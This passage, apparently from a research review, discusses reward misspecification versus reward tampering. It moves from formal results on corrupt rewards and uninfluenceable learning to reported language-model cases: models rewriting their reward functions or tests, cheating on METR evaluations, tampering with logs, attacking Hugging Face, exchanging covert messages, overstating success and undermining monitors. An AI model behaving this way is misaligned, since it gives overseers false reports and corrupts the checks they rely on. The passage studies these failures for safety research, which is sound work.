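which is the same as in the original world. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds must add up to t, because each step is worth Ṙ(s) in one and 1 − Ṙ(s) in the other.

Let M be the most true reward that any policy can collect in the original world, and m the least. The most that any policy can collect in the mirror world is then t − m. If the agent collects G in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world, and its regrets are

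original world: M − G

mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

In a small example, the robot observes a reward of 1 for standing in the shower and 0.6 for baking cakes.

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward in one world | True reward in its mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
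| Standing in the shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baking cakes | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that always showers has no regret in one world and a regret of 1 per step in the other. A robot that tosses a coin has a regret of 0.5 in both, and no policy has a better worst case. More experience doesn't help, since every visit to the shower returns the same 1. That 1 could be deserved, or it could come from a badly chosen rule, or from a broken or hijacked sensor. Reward data alone fit all three.

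Assuming that corruption is rare is not enough to solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues consider worlds in which only a few states can be corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They compare a standard agent with one that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward. Both can do almost as badly as possible. The second agent does not aim for corrupt reward, but it cannot identify the corrupt states. It settles in the state that looks best on the evidence, which is corrupt in one of the possible worlds. With 100 states at risk, of which two may be corrupt, its regret can reach 0.99 per step.

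Choosing at random among states with high observed reward gives better protection, for the same reason that quantilisation does. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, an agent that does this has an average regret of at most about 0.06. In a test grid, one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and each goal tile was worth 0.9. With four goal tiles, ordinary Q-learning observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.009. An agent that chose randomly among tiles showing at least 0.8 observed about the same reward but earned a true reward of 0.77. With only one goal tile, the random agent's true reward fell to 0.05. Randomness helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and a designer may not know whether they do.

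### Checking a reward from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If the state corrupts the sensor, the agent's only evidence about its reward comes from the corrupted sensor. The robot could get better evidence by standing in the kitchen and asking someone whether showering is useful. Decoupled approval applies a similar idea to actions.

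Everitt and colleagues extend their model so that an agent in one state can observe a reward for another. Suppose that at most q states produce false observations. The agent can then learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the observations are false, so the majority must be right. If the shower is the only state that produces false observations, q is 1, and observations from three different states are enough.

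The difference shows up even with two states, each worth 0 or 1, when at most one of them is corrupt. An agent that observes from both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1 can be certain of those values, because any others would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent observes each state's value only while in that state. If it observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, it can exclude only one of the four possible pairs of values, the one that makes both observations false.

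The paper considers several practical sources of such evidence. Stories could plausibly meet the conditions, because they can describe almost any situation and an agent can hear them in many places. So could a supervisor's careful evaluations of past situations, made once the agent is back in a secure laboratory. Watching a person act is a borderline case, because an action mainly reveals what the person thinks of the places she can reach from where she is.

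These results treat corruption as dependent on where the agent is. They also assume that the agent cannot change the corruption function, and the researchers leave open the case of an agent that builds a delusion box around itself. The vote works only against errors that differ between viewpoints, such as those from a wet sensor. If everyone the robot asks wrongly believes that pouring bleach down the drain is harmless, it will get the same wrong answer in every room.

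### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Learning a reward can create a new reason to tamper. If an agent will be judged by whichever reward function it ends up learning, it may try to learn one that is easy to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10, and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can get the higher-valued option by asking the mother.

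The researchers call a learning process uninfluenceable if it amounts to discovering a fact about the world. Formally, the probability of learning reward function R after a history h must have the form

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ

The factor P(R | μ) is a fixed rule that links each environment to a reward function. The agent's history affects only the other factor, P(μ | h), which is the probability that the agent is in environment μ given what it has seen. If the parents always agree, the child's learning has this form, because the child can ask either parent to find out which kind of world it lives in.

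If the learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent also can't change which reward function it learns on average. Armstrong and colleagues call this weaker property unriggability and show that it isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the average is unchanged. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

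The researchers tested the career example in a small grid. A pile of money was one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The researchers defined the mother's answer as the correct one. A standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it met first, and weighted the two careers equally if it met neither. A second agent used an uninfluenceable process, in which the reward is determined by what the mother would say if asked.

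| What the parents would say | Standard agent's best plan | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Uninfluenceable agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
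| Both the same, either equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The agents knew these probabilities. In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because only the conversation changes its reward. In the second, it avoids both parents. It can predict that they would say "doctor", but half of its reward still comes from banking until they tell it so.

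The uninfluenceable agent did well because its learning process relied on the parent whom the researchers had defined as right. The definition of uninfluenceable learning does not require this. P(R | μ) can be any fixed rule, including one that reverses both parents' advice or always returns "banker". If the father had been right in the first case, the same agent would still have been unable to manipulate its learning, but it would have learned the wrong reward, gone straight to the money, and earned −0.1 instead of 9.9.

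### Two designs for uninfluenceable learning

Everitt and colleagues (2021) analyse two ways for an agent to learn the intended reward. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown and estimates it using data from people. One example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. A person and an agent share a reward function that only the person knows, and the agent infers it from the person's actions.

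A direct learner cannot tamper with the intended reward function, because nothing it does changes what the designer wanted, but it could still affect the data it learns from. Everitt and colleagues show that its only instrumental goal in affecting the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward. This holds when the data affect the world only through the agent's actions, the intended reward function carries no information about how the world will behave, and rewards do not depend on the data themselves. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to her as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

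The alternative is a counterfactual reward function, the one that would have resulted if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximise the reward that the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, because its own message is no evidence of what the person would have written.

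In the grid, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that she would have corrected the weights if it had followed that policy, so it collects diamonds. Under the three assumptions that protect a TI-considering agent, this agent's only instrumental goal for the installed reward function is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one.

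Both results allow the agent to seek information, which is usually welcome but can go too far. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about her preferences.

### Where the specification problem returns

A direct learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | data) ∝ P(data | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last factor is the prior, which is how plausible each reward function was before any data arrived. The factor before it is the likelihood, a model of what people would do or say if that reward function were the intended one. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot check the likelihood against experience. The designer has to specify the likelihood, and a mistake in it has the same effect as a mistake in a reward function.

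Suppose the agent in the grid starts out thinking the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, and she sets the weights to favour diamonds. If users in the designer's model set the weights correctly nine times in ten, the agent becomes 90 percent sure that she wants diamonds. If the model has this backwards, so that users in it are wrong nine times in ten, the same setting makes the agent 90 percent sure that she wants rocks. More data doesn't necessarily help. If a confused user makes the same wrong setting three times, and each counts in the model as independent evidence with 90 percent reliability, the agent will be 99.9 percent sure of the wrong answer.

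A common likelihood, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better actions more often but sometimes make random mistakes. Everitt and colleagues (2021) point out that this assumption does not describe data the agent has tampered with. The agent may also dismiss a genuine correction because its model labels the correction as uninformative.

Everitt and colleagues (2017) describe a case in which an agent that learns from a person's actions goes wrong without any motive to tamper. In one of two places, the agent always perceives the person as trying to stay, whatever she really does. This has two possible explanations: she likes the place, or the agent's perception is faulty and she is trying to leave. The probabilities of movement are chosen so that both explanations predict the same observations. An agent that considers faulty perception less likely concludes that she likes the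 place, so it stays there forever, with the maximum possible regret.

A counterfactual agent does not need a likelihood if it can learn how people update the reward function and the same causes would operate under the safe policy, but its result depends on that policy. If the safe policy in the grid were to stand still, the agent would never have met the user, so the weights would have stayed reversed and the counterfactual reward would favour rocks. If the user would have set the weights wrongly, the agent will optimise the wrong weights. It may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy, for example because the user spotted the problem only by watching what the agent actually did.

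Uninfluenceable learning processes are harder to repair late. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to specify a great deal in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires precise definitions of "asking" and "parent". Everitt and colleagues (2021) suggest a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if that process will never change. The agent would then have no reason to stop a user from replacing the process if the process caused problems.

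### Why behaviour does not settle what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the agent cannot also learn the missing model of human behaviour from observation alone, however long it watches people.

We can model a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, that turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For example, someone who loses at chess every week may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at losing.

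To make the task as easy as possible, the proof gives the observer perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. The observer still cannot exclude any reward function R, because the person's behaviour could come from a planner that produces it whatever R is. Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes nobody's choices. Watching a rational person in enough environments can remove much of the remaining ambiguity about rewards, but the observer cannot determine how rational the person is, however many situations it sees.

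Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They find that some of the simplest explanations of a person's behavior are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way. In another, she wants at every moment to do exactly what she is doing. In a third, she wants to do anything else and always chooses the worst option.

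Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that is almost as simple. If she wants R and pursues it with planner p, the same behaviour follows if she wants −R and her planner always does the reverse of what p would do given that reward. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program. This is the same mirror world as in the no-free-lunch theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann use that theorem to show that an agent acting on an inferred reward function may suffer at least half of the worst possible regret.

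They also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each human bias is. For instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are rational.

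People work out what others want every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. They accept that current methods of learning from behaviour perform well on many clearly defined problems, but their result shows that these methods depend on assumptions about people that the designer has to choose. The observer in the proof sees everything accurately, so this difficulty would remain even if nobody could tamper with the evidence.

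### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function, and even a flawed one contains information about what they intended. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one instead of as its goal. It infers which intended rewards would have led a sensible designer to write this function for the environment she had in mind.

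Suppose a designer tests a boat on a course where each target appears only once, and rewards it for hitting targets. The boat follows the course, which is good behaviour whether she wanted it to hit targets or to finish the race. The agent therefore can't infer from her choice of reward which of the two she wanted.

On a new course with a lagoon where targets reappear, the two goals favor different actions. Suppose circling the lagoon is worth 1.2 if the goal is to hit targets and 0 if it is to finish the race, while racing normally is worth 1 either way. An agent that considers the goals equally likely expects 0.6 from circling and 1 from racing, so it races. If it were 90 percent sure that the goal was to hit targets, it would expect 1.08 from circling and would circle. A more cautious agent, which compares plans by their worst plausible value, would still race.

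This works if the written reward led to good behaviour where the designer tried it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that avoids several restrictive assumptions of earlier work, including the assumption that the written reward produces near-optimal performance. The real CoastRunners designers chose their reward for a course that already contained the lagoon, so an agent that assumed they understood the consequences would take their choice as evidence that they wanted the boat to circle.

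Inverse reward design is less exposed to tampering than methods that rely on continuing feedback, because the designer writes the reward before the agent acts. But it still assumes that the agent receives the reward as the designer wrote it and that its sensor readings of the new environment are accurate.

### Repairing a reward with continuing feedback

In the Atari experiments, continuing feedback kept agents from exploiting the reward models for long. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that when an agent learns its reward and maximises it at the same time, the person's feedback becomes a target for optimisation.

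Learning a whole reward function from people's judgements takes a lot of feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from the designer's flawed function and learn only a correction to it:

repaired reward = written reward + correction

Preference-Based Reward Repair repeats four steps. It trains an agent on the current version of the reward. It then collects examples of behaviour from that agent and from a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. An evaluator picks the better example from each of a set of pairs. Finally, the method uses all the comparisons so far to fit a new correction to the reward.

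Many corrections would fit the same comparisons, so the method favours some over others. Where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method tends to leave both rewards unchanged. Where the ranking is wrong, it tends to lower the reward of the worse example rather than raise that of the better one. If the written reward gives circling 120 points and finishing 100, and the evaluator prefers finishing, the method will tend to take more than 20 points off circling. This suits written rewards that are too high for some unwanted behaviour, which the researchers consider the usual fault. Both tendencies weaken as training continues, so the method can still make other kinds of correction.

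They tested it on simulations of traffic, an epidemic and diabetes treatment, and on a grid in which an agent waters tomatoes, with three training runs for each. After two rounds of repair, it outperformed every alternative in three of the four tasks and matched the best alternative in traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. By the end, the repaired rewards produced better behaviour than the reference policy in all four tasks. But in the diabetes task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, as happens with other over-optimised reward models.

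One version of the method has a proven limit on how fast its total regret can grow, provided that the true return is a linear function of known features. The researchers tested a simpler version, which this proof does not cover. They prove that the simpler version's policy, once it stops changing, is at least as good as the reference policy. This second proof assumes that every relevant pair of examples is compared without error, and that the evaluator judges each example by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

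In the experiments, a program generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some random error. The agent could not mislead this evaluator, so the results show that the method can repair a wrong reward when the feedback is secure. In the tomato task, for example, dry tomatoes look watered when the agent visits a sprinkler, and the written reward counts them as watered. The program could correct this because it had access to the tomatoes' true state. A person who saw only the agent's camera view might prefer the behaviour that made the most tomatoes look watered, and the repair would then teach the agent to keep visiting the sprinkler.

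## What do language models show about the two failures?

Researchers usually study tampering and misspecification separately. They supply accurate feedback when testing a defence against tampering, and feedback the agent can't corrupt when testing a repair for a wrong reward. Developers of language models can seldom count on either kind of feedback. They train one model on many tasks, some with flawed rewards and some with graders the model can tamper with. The model may apply what it learned on one task to another, so a wrong reward on one task could lead to tampering on a different one.

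### From flattery to tampering

Denison and colleagues looked for this effect in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a curriculum of tasks whose rewards were increasingly easy to game, starting with sycophancy, in which a model earns reward by telling people what they want to hear. The models then entered an environment where they could rewrite their own reward function. They sometimes did so, although the curriculum had never explicitly trained them to.

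Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, put the rate of tampering below 1 percent in environments the models had not trained on. But retraining the models on behaviour without gaming did not eliminate the tampering, and neither did training them to be harmless.

Flattery is reward gaming and rewriting the reward function is tampering, but a model could learn both from the same experience. When it earns reward for flattering someone, training might strengthen a narrow tendency to agree with people, or a broader tendency to work out what the grader rewards and supply that in place of the intended work. Both tendencies earn the same reward on the flattery task, so results on that task can't show which one the model has learned. The difference appears when the model can edit its reward function, because only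 a model that has learned to satisfy graders has a reason to do so.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly proposes that harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. The survey ranks exploits from superficial ones, such as writing longer answers, to rewriting tests and falsifying observations, and suggests that stronger optimisation pushes models up the scale. It attributes all of them to a "proxy gap" between the true objective and the reward. This emphasises what the exploits have in common, but it doesn't distinguish cases where the reward rule was wrong from cases where the model corrupted the rule's result.

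If the explanation is right, defending only against tampering is not enough. A flattery task may contain nothing for the model to tamper with, but even if the task is secure, the model could learn from it to satisfy graders and then do so by tampering in a less secure environment. Correcting a reward that favours flattery might therefore reduce tampering elsewhere. The retraining results suggest that this correction should come early, since later training did not fully undo the effect.

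A tampering rate below 1 percent can also grow during training. Suppose a model tampers successfully in one episode out of 1,000, and tampering earns far more reward than honest work. In 100,000 training episodes, it would tamper about 100 times even if it learned nothing from its first successes. In practice, each success would make the next more likely, unless someone noticed the tampering or removed the model's access.

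Uuk and colleagues included the curriculum study in a review of 19 studies relevant to whether developers could lose control of AI systems. Three members of the team rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole of it, and would generalise beyond the experiment. They gave the curriculum study "proceed with caution" on all three criteria and called its evidence "weakly plausible". That label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour.

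Uuk and colleagues accept that models can generalise from gaming to tampering, but question whether they would under natural conditions. Their main objection is that the curriculum was artificial. The original researchers arranged the tasks from less to more gameable, and ordinary training may not contain such a sequence. Uuk and colleagues assessed only one other study under this heading, by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), which found specification gaming in reasoning models. Because that is a different behaviour, the two positive results provide weaker support than two tests of the same claim would.

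### When cheating spreads beyond the reward

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) bears on this objection because it concerns production reinforcement learning, which developers use for their products. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, three months before the paper appeared, so their rating does not take it into account.

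According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a MIRI overview, learning to reward hack drastically increased other unintended behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. The damage from an exploitable reward can therefore extend well beyond the task on which the model learned to exploit it. Disrupting a monitor can be tampering if the monitor helps determine the reward, but sabotaging safety research is neither tampering nor gaming unless it earns reward. "Reward hacking" covers both failures, though, so the result doesn't show whether a misspecified reward would be enough to cause this increase without tampering.

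Anthropic tried to remove the behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward. This worked in casual chats but not on more complex tasks. A developer who tested only the chats would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Inoculation prompting was more successful. During training, the developer tells the model that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that exploits the reward is then following its instructions, so training does not teach it to disregard what people ask for. The reward function and the grader stay the same, but the model learns something different from them, which may keep a fault in one reward from affecting its behavior on other tasks. The developer can also keep watching for exploits to learn which rewards need repair.

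Rogero adds that no one has a good understanding of why inoculation prompting works and that later research found gaps in it. Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one defence among several. It also leaves the original task unsolved, since allowing cheating in the instructions does not make a program that cheats its tests any more useful.

In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues (2026), a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, fine-tuned OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers prefer and what the grading algorithm rewards. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. Turner's view is that trained agents do not usually pursue reward, and this result is evidence against applying that view to such models. A model that tries to satisfy its grader has a reason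 both to game a bad rule and to tamper with a good one.

### Both failures in one set of grids

Few experiments measure both failures in the same models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did so in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted small grid environments that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017 into text. A language model reads a map made of characters and chooses to move up, down, left or right. Each grid has an observed reward and a hidden reward that represents what the designer intended.

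In Absent Supervisor, the shorter path to the goal crosses a penalised square. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes it. The reward function is wrong, and nothing interferes with it. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, while the hidden reward counts those that are watered, so using the bucket is input tampering.

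| Model | Absent Supervisor: observed | Absent Supervisor: hidden | Tomato Watering: observed | Tomato Watering: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 7.78 | 3.78 |

The highest possible hidden reward is about 40 in Absent Supervisor and 15 in Tomato Watering, so none of the models did either task well.

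The two faults affect comparisons between models differently. In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward overstates every model's performance by 13 to 17 points but still ranks the four models correctly. In Tomato Watering, it ranks them in exactly the reverse order. GPT-5-mini has the highest observed reward and the lowest hidden reward, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct, whose two rewards are equal, watered the most tomatoes. A developer who chose a model by its observed reward would therefore have picked the best of the four in Absent Supervisor and the worst in Tomato Watering. However, four models are too few to establish a pattern, and three of the hidden scores for watering are close together.

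These results are weak evidence about what the models were trying to do. The prompts gave them the map, their own symbol and the available moves, but no goal or information about rewards. The models took the short path in Absent Supervisor whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not taking advantage of its absence. Çağatan and Zhao call the gap in Tomato Watering consistent with exploiting the observations, but a model that wandered onto the bucket without understanding it would produce the same gap. Good scores can also be accidental. In a grid that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect.

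A third grid, Boat Race, rewards an agent for crossing arrows on a circular track. The researchers tested whether stating the goal would help there. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48 without that instruction. Missing instructions therefore explain only part of the poor performance.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In Absent Supervisor, the largest started at −62.5 on both rewards. Its observed reward rose to about 40 and its hidden reward to about 25, though the run ended before training had fully converged. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden, and the third stalled. Training therefore improved the intended outcome, but it also opened a gap between the two rewards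 that had hardly existed before.

In Boat Race, the trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. A difference of about 2 points in observed reward therefore corresponded to a difference of almost 50 in hidden reward.

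More precise credit for individual steps did not fix the problem, and neither did a longer memory of past moves or a bonus for unpredictable choices. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the problem. In each case, the model found an easy source of reward early and never discovered the better policy, and more precise credit can't help a model that never tries the right steps.

The researchers trained on Absent Supervisor and Boat Race but not on Tomato Watering. To test whether gaming leads to tampering without a specially arranged curriculum, one could train a model only on Absent Supervisor and then give it the bucket in Tomato Watering. If it used the bucket more often than it did before training, then training on the wrong reward in one grid would have made it more likely to tamper in another.

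### Cheating when there is no reward to gain

Much of the evidence from the most capable models comes from evaluations, in which a finished model receives a score but no reward. METR, which tests AI systems independently of their developers, explains cheating in these evaluations as a habit that the model probably learned when similar behaviour earned reward in training (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025).

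An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of METR's software tasks and in roughly 30 percent on a second set, which concerned AI research. On one task in the second set, it eventually cheated in every run. The model could see the entire scoring function in the second set, which may have made the function easier to bypass and drawn the model's attention to that possibility. Those tasks may also have been harder.

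The CoastRunners agent had no way to learn that its designers wanted it to finish the race. But o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intentions. METR then added instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
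| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The difference between 70 and 80 percent is only two runs, which is too few to tell which wording works best. But the table does show that stating the intention was not enough to stop the behaviour. A model can represent the intended reward accurately and still act on habits it learned from a different reward.

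METR's figures may be too low, because each of its two detection methods missed cheating that the other found when they were compared on another model. Deciding what counted as reward hacking was also difficult. On one task, o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly believed were stored nearby, and METR counted these failed attempts as reward hacking.

By 2026, evaluators were finding such behaviour in many models. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one METR test. An AI auditor used by the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts at programming problems by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. The evidence is less clear on whether more capable models cheat more. Two of the comparisons Rogero cites found that they generally do, each with one developer's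 models as an exception, and a third found the opposite.

Cheating can also make a model's ability impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.) The estimate depended mainly on what METR did with the cheating runs:

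- Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave about 11.3 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

R&D World reports these figures and quotes METR's conclusion that none of them is a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the cheating runs also discards data from some of the most informative tasks.

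Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a set of long tasks, with three honest successes, three successes by cheating and four failures. Its success rate is 30 percent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 43 percent if the tester discards those attempts, and 60 percent if the tester counts them as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it would extend beyond these tasks only if cheating counted as success. A developer who used that uncorrected score as a reward would reinforce all six successes, including the three achieved by cheating.

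The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved both the scorer and systems far outside the test. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an inquiry by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, says in a summary of the same title (2026) that the agents developed a cheat for the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

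According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked. They inferred this from records, and noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were falsified, so the motive is less certain than the attack itself.

Training may have contributed. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in early July, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero argues that training during this period reinforced cooperation in finding exploits. This would follow if the exploits raised the models' rewards, but confirming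 it would require a comparison with models trained without such access.

None of these evaluations gave the models a reward, so the categories apply only by analogy. The table classifies each behaviour as if the score were a reward.

| Behaviour | Effect on the scoring process | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| o3 changes tests or scoring code | Alters the process | Tampering |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max submits a known solution | None | Gaming |
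| GPT-5.6 Sol obtains hidden tests | Reveals part of the process | Gaming |
| Agents at OpenAI try to alter logs | Would falsify evidence | Input tampering, if the scorer used the logs |
| The same agents attack Hugging Face to study the scorer | None established | Unclear |

A model that obtains hidden tests and only reads them exploits a misspecified reward rather than tampering with it, even though it breaks a security rule. The scoring is unchanged, and the model's program earns exactly the score that the implemented scoring rule should give. That rule rewards passing the tests, whereas the designer wanted the model to solve the problem without seeing them. Although the failure is misspecification, keeping the tests out of reach is more practical than improving the scoring rule, which would have to distinguish two identical programs by how the model arrived at them.

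Behaviour in ordinary use is even harder to classify as one failure or the other. The research organisation Transluce examined real coding conversations and found high rates of agents overstating their success and weakening monitoring or review. Rogero reports that nearly 2 percent of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. A false claim of success could mislead the person who supplies the reward if a developer later trains on users' ratings, but it affects no reward if the conversation is never used for training.

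### Taking the tests out of the model's reach

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, ran a controlled experiment that shows how much of this behaviour depends on access to the grader. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, to solve programming problems. A program received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. In one condition, the model could also rewrite the tests, though the prompt did not suggest it.

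Both models went through three phases. For about the first ten training steps, they often rewrote the tests, but their own programs usually still failed them. They then mostly tried to solve the problems. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests checked nothing. This happened in five runs of each model with different random seeds.

The models returned to rewriting the tests because it earned more reward. A model whose programs always compile and pass 15 percent of the time earns an average of 0.5 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.95, while one that successfully rewrites the tests earns 3.5 every time. When the researchers used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to rewriting the tests, although Llama-3.2-3B did. Limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each training update made both models return sooner. Tampering therefore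 depended on how hard it was to earn reward by solving the problems, as well as on whether the model had access to the tests.

Nobody had first trained these models on flattery or a series of gameable tasks. A model may learn to tamper from a wrong reward, but it can also learn to do so from a sensible reward if the grader is unprotected.

Wu and Tang tried several remedies that left the access in place. In one, a second language model judged whether each answer exploited the evaluator, and answers it flagged were penalised during training. In another, they used pairs of sentences about taking or avoiding shortcuts, none of them about programming, to find a pattern of internal activity associated with shortcuts. They then reduced the reward when this pattern was unusually strong.

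| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: rewrites tests | Phi-4-mini: solves problems | Llama-3.2-3B: rewrites tests | Llama-3.2-3B: solves problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests open to rewriting | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Open, with an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Open, with a penalty on internal activity | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests protected | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

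To measure rewriting, the researchers gave every trained model access to the tests, including those that had trained without it. They measured problem-solving without access, so cheating could not raise those scores. Protecting the tests during training worked best by both measures. The effect lasted after the protection was removed, because models that had never earned reward by rewriting tests rarely did so when given access. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is generally simpler than their method, and they left the tests open to study tampering.

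The intended rule was to reward a program for passing the tests, and protecting the tests ensured that the model received the reward this rule called for. Because the experiment used the same rule in every condition, it can't show what a model would learn from protected tests that reward the wrong programs.

### Faithful graders with the wrong standard

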